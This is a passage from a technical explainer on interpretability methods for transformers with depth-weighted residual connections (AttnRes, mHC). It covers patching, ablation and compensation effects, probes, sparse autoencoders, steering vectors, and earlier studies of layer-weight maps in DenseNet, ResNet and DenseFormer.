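In Block AttnRes, later sublayers of the same block add their outputs to the patched partial sum, so the clean values remain part of the finished block sum. In mHC, the analyst has to replace all the streams together, because patching only one leaves the corrupted information in the others, and mixing can carry it back into the patched stream.

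Fast inference code can invalidate a patch without raising an error. The Kimi Team's two-phase method computes the finished blocks' contributions to every read in a new block before that block's first sublayer runs, then adds the partial sum's contribution as each sublayer runs. If an analyst replaces the finished sums halfway through a block, the rest of that block still uses the old contributions. Patching at block boundaries is safer, as is using slower code that performs each read separately. Patching every token and comparing the result with the clean prediction would reveal the problem.

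An analyst can also replace only some of the stored vectors. If replacing the sum of layers 13 to 24 at the landmark's last token restores "Paris", the difference between the two prompts in that block is enough to change the answer. An ordinary stream patch shows at which depth the information is available but not which layers wrote it. To identify those layers in an ordinary transformer, the analyst has to reconstruct the sum from the recorded outputs. In either design, a partial replacement combines information from two prompts in a way that may never occur in normal use, so the model may respond unusually.

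### Testing one link at a time

Path patching is simpler with Full AttnRes because each read keeps its sources separate. To patch the link from source $i$ to reader $l$, the analyst replaces $i$ only in $l$'s read. Setting the link's depth weight to zero removes it.

In Block AttnRes, links run from whole blocks, so to test one MLP inside a finished block, the analyst must subtract its corrupted output from the block sum, add the clean output, and use the altered sum in a single read. The analyst must also recalculate the reader's gain for that sum, because its direction has changed.

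K3 has roughly a thousand depth weights per token, so an analyst could mask each link in turn, at all tokens at once, with about a thousand runs per prompt. Testing each pair of sublayers would take about 17,000 runs. If two links carry the same information, masking either one alone may have no effect, so a thorough search would also have to mask combinations of links.

An mHC model has no single weight per link to mask, but an analyst can still patch the path by adding $c_{i\to l}(v_i^{\text{clean}} - v_i)$ to the input of sublayer $l$. Here $c_{i\to l}$ is the coefficient derived earlier, calculated from the corrupted run's maps.

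Measuring the size of contributions between layers can help researchers choose which links to test. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) did this for a model with several residual branches that never mix. Nearby sublayers contribute the most in every residual network, so the comparison subtracted the pattern of a reference model. The extra width mostly served a few long paths, which preserved the outputs of early layers whose attention takes less compute and delivered them to layers with full softmax attention. These paths would be good candidates for patching, which could show whether the model's answers depend on them.

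### What to do with the depth weights

In AttnRes, replacing a source changes both its content and its gain. The analyst can freeze the depth weights at their values from the corrupted run or let the model recompute them. If one read receives $v_i'$ instead of $v_i$, its input is, up to scale,

$$\text{frozen:}\quad \sum_{j\neq i} g_j v_j + g_i v_i', \qquad\qquad \text{recomputed:}\quad \sum_{j\neq i} g_j v_j + g_i' v_i',$$

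where $g_i'$ is the gain of the new vector. The other gains stay the same.

Freezing the gain and recomputing it can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier example, the sources are $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the query is $(1,0)$. The gain-weighted sum is $(10.945, 3.718)$, so the second coordinate is 0.34 times the first. If $(-1,1)$ replaces $(1,1)$ and the gain stays frozen, the sum becomes $(5.508, 3.718)$ and the ratio rises to 0.68. But the new vector points away from the query, so its real gain is 0.37 instead of 2.72. With this gain, the sum is $(7.859, 1.368)$ and the ratio falls to 0.17.

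Neither answer is wrong, since they answer different questions:

| Treatment of the weights | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Recompute them | What would the model do if the source had this value? |
| Freeze them | What does the new content do if the reader weights it as before? |
| Mask a source and renormalise the rest | Does the model rely on this link? |
| Keep the old sources but use the clean run's weights | Does the difference lie in how the reader weights its sources? |

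Recomputing the depth weights is the natural choice for activation patching because they are part of the model's normal computation. A complete cut also requires recomputing them, since weights from the corrupted run would prevent the model from reproducing its clean prediction. Freezing the weights is better for comparison with direct attribution, which also holds them fixed. Freezing removes "routing feedback", Su's term for the source's effect on the weights.

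Javadov used masking and renormalising to test which groups of sources a small Block AttnRes model relies on. The method sets the weights of the chosen sources to zero and divides the rest by their sum:

$$\tilde\alpha_j = \frac{m_j\,\alpha_j}{\sum_k m_k\,\alpha_k},$$

where $m_j$ is 0 for a masked source and 1 otherwise. This is the same as recomputing the softmax without the masked sources. With one softmax per read, the denominator cancels as before, so when an analyst removes a whole source from one read, all the reasonable treatments give the same result. They differ only when the analyst replaces the source with another vector or removes part of it. As Javadov points out, masking tests whether the model relies on a path and does not delete the information, which other paths may also carry.

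### Removing and restoring streams

In mHC, a similar choice arises for the read, write and mixing maps. The model computes them from a normalised copy of all the streams together, so zeroing one stream can change how the model uses every stream. Peng and colleagues avoided this by recording the maps in a normal run and freezing them. Their results therefore cover the content of the streams but not how the model would adjust its routing if a stream were missing.

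Their model has 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of them from its recorded values. To measure the damage, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are the same as in the normal run and grows as they diverge. The recovery score is the share of the damage that disappears when one stream returns:

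$$\text{Recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with one stream restored}}{\text{KL with both streams zeroed}}.$$

The table gives the average scores over all layers, rearranged by pair.

| Streams zeroed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% | 25.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% | 5.83 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% | 4.69 |
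| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% | 22.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% | 15.86 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% | 1.29 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are functionally redundant, since restoring either can repair most of the damage. By contrast, restoring stream 3 recovers 15.86 points more than restoring stream 1, although the two have similar representations. Similar representations are therefore not enough to show that streams are interchangeable.

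However, pairs 0–1 and 1–2 are even more lopsided. A simpler description of the table is that stream 1 contributes the least, because restoring it always recovers less than restoring its partner. A separate patching experiment partly fits this description. When the team changed one word in the prompt and patched single streams, streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 kept a strong effect into the middle layers.

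Recovery scores of 75% to 81% are also weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams each shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, and neither can compensate for losing the other. Zeroing both produces four times the KL divergence of zeroing one, so restoring either stream scores 75%. The approximation fails for large changes, so this doesn't rule out redundancy. But the right baseline for a recovery score is the score that separate, additive effects would produce, rather than zero.

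The model's limited abilities also restrict what the experiment can show. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed the team's check that the model could answer correctly, so the team could not use the standard approach of tracing correct facts. They measured changes in the whole output distribution instead. The model was also trained on only about 3.2 billion tokens, and a fully trained model might split computation between streams differently.

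Other mHC models may have a clearer imbalance. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, examined small mHC-lite models in which one stream provided most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. Removing that stream should damage the model far more than removing any other. They also note that stream numbering is arbitrary, since renumbering the streams and their maps together leaves the model unchanged. Stream 2 in one training run therefore need not correspond to stream 2 in another.

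Oldenburg and colleagues removed streams one at a time from a model that had gained its multiple streams during fine-tuning. For each prompt, they zeroed one stream's routing and measured how much the gap between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer changed. The prompts tested verb agreement, capital cities, phrase completion and identifying who receives something in a sentence. Which stream mattered most depended on the prompt, with little sign of a dominant stream. Like the lens readings from this model, the result may not apply to models that have several streams from the start.

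The same team fine-tuned versions of the model with some of the maps held fixed. The test loss was 1.32 when the model could learn all of them. It rose to 1.36 without mixing between streams, 1.43 when sublayers had to write equally to all streams, and 1.46 when they had to read all streams equally. The loss was 2.00, the same as before fine-tuning, when both reading and writing were held equal.

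The update rule explains this last result. If every sublayer reads the average of the streams and writes equally to all of them, the average behaves exactly like the original residual stream, regardless of the mixing. Learned mixing can therefore affect the output only if reading or writing is uneven. These experiments show what a model can learn without a component, but not how much a trained model depends on it. Replacing the mixing maps of a trained model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tests this dependence more directly.

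### When later layers compensate

Removing an important component can have a small effect because later layers may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter model and factual prompts. They removed a layer by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer's logit, and later MLPs that normally lowered this logit lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer changed the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one might expect additional damage in later layers. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so it had no obvious reason to learn to cope with missing parts.

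*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads in several models and on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied between heads, so an analyst can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every ablation result.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this compensation comes from some later components opposing an earlier signal all the time, rather than responding to damage. In their account, removing the signal also removes the opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models, where one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They changed the signal step by step from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, rather than deleting it. The later components' contributions should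 change in proportion to the signal if they opposed it all along, but stay flat at first and then jump if they switched on only after damage.

The results fit the second explanation. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted those at two intermediate strengths, with a median error of 9% of the response range. On a second task, in which GPT-2 Small identifies the person who receives something in a sentence, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach showed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence for constant opposition in these cases. However, the team chose the components for the true-or-false task by their links to words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of opposing to reinforcing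 components may not be typical. The lines also held only within the signal's natural range.

Under either explanation, a small ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant. The stream experiments are also harder to interpret, because restoring one of two zeroed streams leaves the model in the same state as zeroing only the other. A high recovery score may therefore mean that the restored stream contains a copy of the missing information, or that later layers reduced the damage. Freezing the mixing maps does not prevent this compensation, because the attention sublayers and MLPs can still respond.

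Compensation is fairly simple to measure in AttnRes. Masking a source only at the output step gives its direct effect on the prediction, since no other sublayer's output changes. Removing the source from every read gives its total effect. If the total effect is smaller, later layers have offset part of the direct effect. They can do this by writing different content or by changing the direction of their outputs, which alters how strongly later readers weight them. Repeating the test with frozen gains separates these two mechanisms. No published study seems to have done this for an AttnRes model.

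An analyst can also change a source gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their neurons. Scaling the source towards zero leaves its gain unchanged, but moving it step by step from its clean to its corrupted value usually changes its direction and therefore its gain. The response could then be nonlinear even if the later sublayers respond linearly, so the analyst should freeze the depth weights before testing for constant opposition.

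## Probes, sparse dictionaries and steering vectors

Probes and sparse dictionaries learn from thousands or billions of recorded activations, whereas a patching experiment needs only a few. Steering vectors are usually computed from averages over such recordings. In an ordinary transformer, nearly everyone records the residual stream, so the main choice is which layer to use. With AttnRes or mHC, an analyst also has to choose which kind of vector to record, and a poor choice can hide information that the model uses. The claims below about AttnRes and mHC are derived from the published update rules unless a source is named.

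### Where to attach a probe

To train a linear probe for the truth of statements, a researcher records an activation $x$ for each of many true and false statements, then fits a direction $u$ and an offset $b$ so that $u\cdot x + b$ is positive for the true ones and negative for the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the information can be read from activations recorded at that point in the model, although the model may not use it.

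Depth mixing offers several candidates for $x$:

| Activation | What it contains | What it can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Sublayer input | The mixture that one sublayer reads | Information in sources to which this sublayer gives little weight |
| Sublayer output | What one sublayer writes | Everything that other sublayers wrote |
| Block sum | The combined output of one block | Other blocks, and anything that cancelled out inside this one |
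| All sources, concatenated | Everything that later sublayers can read at this token | Nothing, but a probe can find more here than a sublayer could use |
| One mHC stream | One of several mixed running sums | Information in the other streams |
| Average of the mHC streams | Something close to an ordinary residual stream | Differences between the streams |
| All mHC streams, concatenated | Everything that later sublayers can read at this token | Nothing, with the same caution as for concatenated sources |

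A probe on a sublayer's input can miss information that later layers can still access, although this input seems the natural replacement for the residual stream because it has the same width and the sublayer uses it. For example, suppose a fact is stored in the second block, and layer 60 gives that block almost no weight while layer 61 gives it a weight of one half. A probe for the fact would fail on layer 60's input and succeed on layer 61's, as if the fact had been lost and then computed again.

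The depth weights also change with the text. On a sublayer's input, the probe's score is $\sum_i \alpha_{i\to l}\,(u\cdot v_i) + b$, so a fact that an early block stores equally strongly in two texts can score high in one and low in the other. A threshold fitted to one kind of text may fail on another. Training the probe on the source output $v_i$ is safer. Multiplying $u \cdot v_i$ by the depth weight $\alpha_{i\to l}$ then gives that source's contribution to the score at sublayer $l$.

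Concatenating K3's sources gives a vector of up to 64,512 numbers (nine times 7,168). The depth weights can't make a probe on this vector miss a fact, but the probe can apply a different direction to each source, whereas an AttnRes reader can only multiply each source by a positive number. Suppose one block writes a signal plus noise, and another writes the same noise in the same direction. The probe can subtract one from the other to recover the signal, but no single read can. A stricter probe, with about 7,200 parameters, would use one direction $u$ for all sources and a non-negative weight for each. Its success would be better evidence that a sublayer could read the fact.

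The same choice arises in DeepSeek V4-Pro. Raschka explains that each token has four residual streams, each a vector of 7,168 entries. If one stream contains a feature and another contains its negative, the two cancel when the streams are averaged, but a sublayer that reads mostly from one stream still receives the feature.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common kind of sparse dictionary. Its encoder calculates the strength of each learned feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

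$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

Most researchers train SAEs on the residual stream. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this vector as encoding "everything the model has computed about the current token". *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives a similar reason, calling it the main pathway for information. Neither description fits an AttnRes sublayer's input, which leaves out whatever the sublayer doesn't attend to and is used only by that sublayer.

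In Block AttnRes, finished block sums are a better place for SAEs. A finished sum doesn't change for the rest of the forward pass, so one dictionary is valid for every later layer. K3 has eight blocks, so eight dictionaries and the token embedding cover everything the output step reads. The main weakness of these dictionaries is that they miss features that one layer writes and another layer in the same block erases. Finding those features requires dictionaries on the partial sum or on single outputs.

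Recording enough activations would take a lot of storage. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes training an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter predecessor of K3 with an ordinary residual stream. Goodfire recorded the stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes after compression. Recording all eight of K3's block sums for the same number of tokens would take roughly 260 terabytes if each vector needed as much space.

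A common test of an SAE is to replace $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat x$ and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In an AttnRes model, the reconstruction loses some content, and if it points in a slightly different direction from $x$, its gain also changes at every later reader. Repeating the test with frozen depth weights would separate the two effects.

A crosscoder encodes activations from several layers into one shared list of features. Barez and colleagues write it as

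$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{in}}^{l}\,h_l + b_{\text{in}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_l = W_{\text{out}}^{l}\,z + b_{\text{out}}^{l}.$$

A crosscoder's layers share one list of features, so a feature found at twenty layers needs only one entry. But each layer has its own encoder and decoder (*fmxcoders*, 2026), so the parameter count grows with the number of layers. A crosscoder with 65,536 features over K3's nine sources would have about 8.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.9 billion for an SAE with the same number of features on a single source.

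Crosscoder results may be easier to interpret on AttnRes sources than on an ordinary stream. In an ordinary model, a feature may appear at twenty layers because one layer wrote it and the stream carried it forward. Block sums don't contain each other, so a feature that appears in three of them must come from sublayers in all three blocks. Crosscoders can also span parallel streams instead of layers, as Alimaskina and colleagues showed with mHC-lite.

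### Transcoders depend less on the residual design

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input through a layer of sparse features. In all of these designs, the MLP still maps one normalised input vector to one output vector, however the model assembled that input. An analyst can therefore train a transcoder on an AttnRes or mHC model by recording the MLP's inputs and outputs. An SAE on the residual stream, by contrast, describes the part of the model that these designs replace.

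According to SGLang, all of K3's MLPs except the first are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through 16 of 896 small networks and two shared ones. This makes them hard to imitate, because a transcoder would have to learn which experts are selected as well as what they compute. As with an SAE, the transcoder's errors would also change the gains of the source it helps to form. Linking features across transcoders requires the depth weights, as in any attribution graph for AttnRes.

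A cross-layer transcoder goes further, using the features it reads at one layer to help predict the outputs of all later MLPs. If $z_l$ are the features read at layer $l$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $m$ is

$$\hat y_m = \sum_{l \le m} D_{l\to m}\,z_l + b_m.$$

The matrices $D_{l\to m}$ don't depend on the text, so the method assumes that a feature has roughly the same influence on a later MLP wherever it occurs. This is an approximation even in an ordinary transformer, but there the feature's vector enters every later input with weight one. In an AttnRes model, a feature from layer 5 might enter layer 60's input with a large weight in one text and almost none in another, and $D_{5\to 60}$ could learn only an average. Restricting each cross-layer transcoder to a single block would help, because the outputs within a partial sum keep the same relative weights.

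### Would separate storage stop features from repeating?

SAEs at different layers of an ordinary transformer learn many of the same features, because the stream carries old information forward. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to remove this repetition with Residualized Sparse Autoencoders. They fitted a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$ to predict the stream at one selected layer from the stream at an earlier one, then trained the later layer's SAE only on the prediction error:

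$$e = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c).$$

Adding the predicted part back reconstructs the whole activation. The team compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs on four layers of Pythia-1.4B and on sets of four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: average cosine similarity of a feature to its closest match, with 80 active features | 0.222 | 0.189 |
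| Pythia: activation variance recovered | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Gemma: rise in loss after replacing all selected layers in one run | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |
| Gemma: accuracy of probes that use five SAE features | 0.865 | 0.901 |

ReSAEs thus recovered less of the activations but preserved more of Gemma's behaviour, so an SAE that reconstructs more variance isn't necessarily better. On Pythia, however, replacing all four layers did less damage with ordinary SAEs when each SAE could use only a few features at once. Ordinary SAEs were also usually better for removing a misleading association from a classifier without harming its main task.

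Block AttnRes does part of what ReSAE does by design, because a block sum contains only the outputs of the layers in that block. In an ordinary transformer, subtracting the earlier stream from the later one gives the same kind of sum, and this subtraction is the ReSAE formula with $A$ equal to the identity matrix and $c$ equal to zero. A dictionary trained on block sums therefore has no features that are there only because the stream carried them forward.

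The fitted matrix $A$ removes more than plain subtraction does, because later layers can also write a feature again, and $A$ can predict some of these new copies. Poduval and colleagues compared their method with ordinary SAEs, not with plain subtraction, so their results don't show how much of the benefit AttnRes would provide without any fitting. Analysts can subtract on ordinary models too, but in AttnRes models later layers read the differences themselves, so the dictionary describes vectors that the model uses.

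AttnRes may also reduce how often layers rewrite features. In an ordinary transformer, a layer might write a feature again because the first copy has become small relative to the growing stream, whereas a layer in an AttnRes model can give the original source more weight. To test this, one could fit the ReSAE map between successive block sums of an AttnRes model, and between the corresponding residual-stream differences in an ordinary model trained on the same data. If AttnRes does reduce rewriting, the map should predict less in the AttnRes model.

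Sublayer inputs would still repeat features, since many sublayers draw on the same sources. ReSAEs would probably work less well on these inputs, because one fixed matrix can't account for depth weights that change with the text.

### Steering an ordinary model

A steering vector is often the difference between two average activations, like the hazard vector described earlier. Researchers usually choose which layer to add it to by testing on separate prompts, according to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). SAE features can also provide the vector. Goodfire used them to steer K2's written reasoning as the model produced it, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering.

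Let $r$ be the added vector, with its strength included. If it enters an ordinary residual stream just before sublayer $l$, a later sublayer $m$ receives

$$h'_m = h_m + r + \sum_{i=l}^{m-1} (v'_i - v_i),$$

where $v'_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$ in the steered run. The vector itself reaches every later sublayer with weight one, and the last term is the response of the sublayers in between.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, by the computer scientist John Hewitt, argues that the linearity of the residual stream is no reason to expect steering to have predictable effects. The stream is a linear combination of sublayer outputs, but the outputs after the injection are nonlinear functions of the changed stream, because MLPs and normalisation are nonlinear and attention may now draw different information from other tokens. The last term is therefore generally not a simple function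 of $r$. The current activation in a feed-forward network without residual connections is also a linear combination of the layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest, and this gives no reason to expect steering to work in such a network.

Hewitt accepts that steering, SAEs and the logit lens often work to some extent. He suggests that residual connections may help training find functions that respond well to additive changes. But that is an empirical matter, and each method has to be judged by its results rather than by the architecture.

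In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) added a vector for a concise style at layer 12 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small ordinary model with 24 layers, and compared it with the resulting change in the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.62 at layer 12, 0.42 at layer 17 and 0.18 at layer 23. If the change was the vector plus a response at right angles to it, the response was more than five times as long as the vector by layer 23.

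The effect of a fixed steering vector also varies between texts. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that this effect depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, almost surely, no real prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. In any architecture, later layers therefore have to process states that never occurred in training.

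An ordinary residual stream carries a steering vector to every later layer, but does not determine how those layers respond. With AttnRes, the vector may not reach all of them.

### Steering an AttnRes model

Adding $r$ to one AttnRes sublayer's input, like patching that input, affects later layers only through the sublayer's output, which those layers may weight heavily or hardly at all. The right strength also differs from that in an ordinary model. The input is a weighted average of sources and is usually shorter than a running sum, so after normalisation the same vector would have a larger effect on the sublayer.

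Adding $r$ to a stored source makes it available to all later readers, but each one weights the source differently, and the addition changes those weights. Up to scale, reader $m$ receives

$$\sum_{j\neq i} g_{j\to m}\,v_j + g'_{i\to m}\,(v_i + r), \qquad g'_{i\to m} = \exp\big(w_m\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i + r)\big).$$

The change in gain can even reverse the effect of steering. For example, with the earlier sources $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and the query $(1,0)$, we can try to strengthen or weaken the first coordinate by changing the third source. The table shows the ratio of the first coordinate of the reader's input to the second.

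| Vector added to $(1,1)$ | Ratio with frozen gains | Ratio with recomputed gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| $(1,0)$ | 3.67 | 3.37 |
| $(-1,0)$ | 2.21 | 4.11 |

Adding $(-1,0)$ raised the ratio instead of lowering it as expected, and raised it more than adding $(1,0)$ did. The added vector turned the third source away from the query, so the reader received less of that source, including its second coordinate.

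Researchers often check a steering vector by reversing its sign. When Zhao did this with the ordinary Qwen model, all six measures moved the other way. A good vector could fail the same check in an AttnRes model because of the gains, so it is worth repeating the check with frozen depth weights.

In Block AttnRes, the closest equivalent of ordinary steering is to add $r$ to the partial sum early in a block. The vector $r$ then stays in constant proportion to the other outputs in that sum until the block ends. After that, each reader scales the finished sum, including $r$, by its own gain.

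There are at least two ways to make the push more uniform:

- **Add the vector at every later read, including the output step.** This leaves the stored sources alone, so the depth weights change only through the sublayers' responses. Steering K3 from layer 49 onwards would take 91 additions per token. The analyst has to decide how to scale the vector at each one, for example in proportion to the length of the input.
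- **Add the vector to a source after removing its components along the pseudo-queries.** K3 has 186 active queries in a space of 7,168 dimensions, so a random direction would lose only about 1% of its length, though a real steering vector might lose more. The addition could still change the gain by lengthening the source, but it could no longer turn the source directly towards or away from a query.

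Neither method seems to have been tested on an AttnRes model. Zhao's main experiment is related to the first, but it used ordinary Qwen models and borrowed only the idea of depth weights, using them to divide a vector's strength among several layers. In one model, adding the vector at a single layer shortened answers by 18.9 characters on average, and spreading the same total strength over several layers shortened them by another 18.6. Zhao had not trained the depth weights for this comparison, so the benefit may come simply from spreading the vector out. In the second model, single-layer steering had no significant effect on length. Vectors for other styles produced 94% to 99% of the intended vector's effect on the main internal and style measures, so the effect was not very specific to the intended style.

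In mHC, adding a vector to one sublayer's input has the same limitation as in AttnRes. But a vector added equally to all streams passes through every mixing step unchanged, because each row of a mixing matrix sums to one.

### What software returns as hidden states

Many interpretability scripts get a model's "hidden states" from a software library and treat them as the residual stream. According to *model output tracing* (2026), Hugging Face's Transformers library collects these states through hooks on the outputs of modules that each model's code specifies. The states a user gets therefore depend on what those modules output.

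The Transformers documentation page *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that keeps four streams per token throughout each block, but its standard description of the output gives the hidden states the usual shape, with one vector per token. The code change *Add DeepSeek V4* replaces the library's standard test of hidden states with one written for this model, which suggests that the real shape is different. It is worth checking the shape before training anything, because code that flattens the data into a list of vectors could treat the four streams as four separate tokens, and an SAE would train on them without raising an error.

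Other libraries return different vectors for the same model. vLLM, a program for running large models quickly, averages the four streams to produce the intermediate states it passes to draft models (small models that guess the next few tokens). In the same code, V4 combines its streams at the end with learned weights that depend on the state. An average over the streams is therefore not exactly a partial sum of the vector V4 decodes, which also matters for a logit lens.

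NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* documents a version whose hidden-states field holds only the final vector. It also describes a fallback for the full mHC computation. The fallback reads the average of the streams and adds each output equally to all of them. This reduces mHC to an ordinary residual stream, so activations recorded with it would not show how V4 normally works.

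It is unclear which vector a request for K3's hidden states returns. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) mentions that a draft model uses K3's intermediate states, but does not specify which ones. It also explains that a single GPU operation mixes the sources and can normalise the result, so a sublayer's raw input may never exist as a separate tensor for a hook to record. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the design broke assumptions in SGLang's standard code for passing data between layers. Goodfire's method for K2 recorded the stream just after each MLP's output was added. Without changes, the same hook on K3 would probably record only the partial sum.

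As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study applying probes, sparse dictionaries or benign steering to K3 or DeepSeek V4. A useful first study could, without a large dictionary, train the same probe on K3's sublayer inputs, on each block sum and on all the sources together, then compare where it succeeds. If the probe did almost as well on the sublayer inputs as on the full set at every depth, most existing probing code would need only small changes.

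## What the weights between layers reveal about which layers matter

An AttnRes model calculates a weight for every source at every read, so an analyst can map which layers draw on which without running any experiment. Researchers published such maps before AttnRes, for image networks starting in 2016 and for a transformer in 2024. Some also deleted connections or whole layers to see how much a network depended on them. The maps and the deletion tests often disagree.

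### DenseNet's filter weights

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, trained a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The layers form three dense blocks, and each layer reads the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. For every pair of layers in a block, the team averaged the absolute values of the filter weights connecting them and plotted the averages as a heatmap.

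In DenseNet, layers spread their weight over many inputs, including the earliest in the block. The final classifier also used the whole last block, but gave more weight to its latest outputs. Layers in the second and third blocks gave the least weight to the outputs of the transition layer, which shrinks the image and passes on the previous block's results. Huang and colleagues concluded that many of these outputs were redundant. A DenseNet variant that compresses them performed well, which supports this conclusion.

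The low weight is weaker evidence than it looks, because the heatmap shows the average weight per feature map (one channel of a layer's output). According to the published layer sizes, an ordinary layer in this network produces 12 feature maps, while the transition layer before the second block produces 160. A layer could therefore give each of those 160 a small weight and still draw more on the transition layer in total than on any other source. The heatmap also leaves out the learned scale that the network applies to each channel before the filters. Huang and colleagues called the average weight only a "surrogate" for dependency, and did not check it by deleting connections from the trained network.

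Two later studies found that the pattern of weights depends on which connections are available. *Exploring Feature Reuse in DenseNet Architectures* (2018) limited each layer to a window of the most recent sources, between 2 and 13 of them. Layers tended to weight the nearest sources most when the window was wide, but not when it was narrow. *Sparsely Aggregated Convolutional Networks* (2018) compared DenseNet with SparseNet, in which each layer reads only some of the earlier ones. Weights shrank with distance in DenseNet but not in SparseNet. The study suggests that SparseNet layers are better at extracting useful features from distant layers. Another possibility is that DenseNet layers use distant sources less because they can get similar information from nearer ones.

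### Deleting layers from a residual network

In an ordinary residual network, every output enters the sum with weight one, so a map of the weights would be uniform. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers instead. Their CIFAR-10 network had 110 layers grouped into 54 modules. They deleted a module by omitting its output from the running sum and changing nothing else.

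Deleting any one module from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the modules that shrink the image, which had a modest effect. In VGG, an older kind of network without residual connections, deleting any single layer reduced performance to chance. Deleting more modules from the residual network, or swapping their order, raised its error gradually. With 10 of the 54 modules deleted, the error was still only about 20%.

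Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. Information can go through each module or skip it, so $n$ modules give $2^n$ paths. Deleting one module leaves half of them intact, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path. However, the output isn't a sum of separate contributions from each path, because each module applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything that reaches it. Another possible explanation is that each module changes the running sum only slightly, so later modules still receive inputs similar to those in training when one is deleted.

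Under either explanation, layers with identical weights had different effects, and most had almost none when deleted alone. A source with little effect is therefore not unusual in these networks, even if it has full weight.

### DenseFormer's small weights

*DenseFormer* (Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) includes similar maps for a transformer with fixed depth weights. The model mixes its sources once per layer. Training starts with a weight of one on the latest output and zero on everything else, so the model begins as an ordinary transformer.

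The learned weights followed much the same pattern in models with 48 and 72 layers and in repeated training runs. The embedding and the most recent few outputs had large weights. Early layers gave the embedding a positive weight and late layers a negative one. The team suggests that late layers subtract the current token to make room for predicting the next one. This fits with the similarity between the embedding and the running vector, which stayed high in the early layers and fell sharply near the end. AttnRes readers can't subtract a source because softmax weights are never negative.

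Most of the other weights were close to zero. The team set the smallest ones to zero in a trained model, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose sharply once they had removed more than 15% of the weights. A 48-layer model has 1,224 weights, so 15% is about 184.

They also trained 48-layer models that lacked most of the weights from the start:

| Connections available during training | Share of weights missing | Perplexity |
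|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | – | 18.61 |
| One weighted sum, after the last layer | 96% | 18.33 |
| Only the last four layers and the embedding | 84% | 18.28 |
| Every twelfth layer | 92% | 17.96 |
| Every fourth layer, with one weighted sum per five layers | 95% | 17.87 |
| All connections | 0% | 17.84 |

A model trained without 95% of the weights did almost as well as the full one, but removing much more than 15% of them from the full model after training seriously damaged it. So a trained network can depend on connections that it could have learned to do without. The table also shows that a map of the weights can mislead a designer, because the largest weights are on recent layers and the embedding, but a model with only those connections got less than half of the improvement.

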